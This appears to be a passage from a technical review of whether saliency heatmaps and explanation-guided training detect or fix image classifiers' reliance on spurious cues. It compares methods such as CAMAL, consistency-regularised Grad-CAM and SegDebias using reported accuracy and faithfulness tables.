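In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in images and trained models to rely on them. They then tested whether heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation could reveal these artefacts to a user who didn't know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The heatmaps could also suggest that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

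*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that heatmaps could reveal a spurious background under controlled conditions. But the study's human participants failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the models' answers.

A preference study can't show whether a heatmap marks what the model relies on. The 41 participants who rated COVAR's images also compared CCI with three other methods, choosing the map that best marked the named class's distinguishing features. They preferred CCI in 91.2% of the comparisons, which shows that its maps match people's idea of what the model should use. If a model relies on the lake, the same people might still prefer a map that misleadingly highlights the duck.

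A more useful study would give people several models, only some with a planted cue, and not tell them what the cue was. It would count how often they found the cue and how often they wrongly suspected a model without one. It would also need a group that saw only the pictures and the models' answers, because people may notice the problem without a heatmap after seeing several ducks in forests labelled "landbird".

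### Whether moving the map onto the object cures the model

If a heatmap for "duck" marks the lake, training the model until the map marks the duck could change the map more than it changes how much the model relies on the lake.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train models with outlines of the named objects. For each image, they compute a Grad-CAM map during training and add a term to the loss:

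λ (β − α)

where α is the average score inside the outline, β is the average outside it and λ sets the strength of the term. A map with averages of 0.2 inside and 0.5 outside adds 0.3λ to the loss. Moving the averages to 0.7 and 0.1 changes this to −0.6λ, so the model has an incentive to move the map onto the object.

The maps changed a lot. The table compares CAMAL on ViT-B/16 with a similar method that takes its target regions from CLIP rather than from outlines.

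| Images | Map IoU, CAMAL | Map IoU, CLIP regions | Accuracy, CAMAL | Accuracy, CLIP regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 42.8 | 1.8 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Pets | 80.2 | 3.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Flowers | 80.7 | 10.1 | 92.5 | 94.2 |

The two versions were about equally accurate, even though the maps barely touched the object in one and covered most of it in the other. CAMAL improved accuracy over ordinary training in most of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but ViT-B/16's accuracy on pets fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. The test images were held out from the same collections used for training, so any link between object and background probably remained. The tests therefore can't show whether CAMAL would help a model recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

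In Hundal and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, the area under the deletion curve was 39% lower with CAMAL than with the CLIP regions, and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher, across all models and datasets. This is evidence that CAMAL's maps mark regions its models use. But each model had its own map, so the order of removal changed along with the model. Removing the object first would probably hurt the other models' performance too. To test whether training increased reliance on the object, the researchers would have to remove the same regions in the same order for both sets of models.

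A study of brain scans shows more clearly that a map can be better placed without being more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to identify three kinds of tumour. They used 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients and compared ordinary training with a method that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. If someone flips a scan, for instance, the map should flip with it. The training did not use the tumours' outlines.

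| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
| Peak of the map on the tumour (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
| Share of the map's total score on the tumour (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps marked the tumour more often, but the three measures of faithfulness disagreed. The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse, and the score for removing whole regions did not change. Akter and colleagues therefore claim better localisation but no general gain in faithfulness.

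Earlier research had found that a model could predict the kind of tumour in this dataset from other parts of the scan, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. A heatmap can follow such a cue consistently through every flip. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% with both ordinary training and the new method, but the map's peak fell on the tumour in only 7% of scans with ordinary training and 13% with the new method. This doesn't prove that the model used cues outside the tumour, but a better-placed map can't rule that out.

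Wu and Cai's method, SegDebias, changes the image instead of the model. The user names the part that should determine the answer, such as the bird, and a segmentation model outlines it. The method then adjusts the background until it is equally similar to "waterbird" and "landbird", puts the bird back and runs CLIP again. It needs no examples of the spurious cue. Their comparison of replacement backgrounds shows how much the choice matters.

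| Picture given to CLIP ViT-L/14 | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| Bird alone | 56.5 | 88.9 |
| Background filled with noise | 33.9 | 60.2 |
| Background repainted at random | 64.3 | 86.2 |
| Background adjusted by SegDebias | 71.6 | 88.2 |

Even when shown only the bird, CLIP got more than 40% of the worst group wrong, so the background was probably not its only problem. The benefits of SegDebias also varied by model. On CLIP ViT-B/16, it raised worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 36.4% but lowered average accuracy from 79.8% to 74.8%. With adjusted images, ViT-L/14's attention maps overlapped more with the bird (79.9%, up from 70.0%), but the model itself had not changed and would be as likely as before to use the background in an unadjusted image.

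Another option is to remove the cue from CLIP's image vector. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split these vectors into concepts and removed the ones for spurious backgrounds, which raised worst-group accuracy on a standard dataset by 22.6%. This method requires someone to decide first which concepts are spurious. With SegDebias, the user names the object instead, so the method can handle an unexpected cue in the background, but it would not remove a watermark on the bird's wing.
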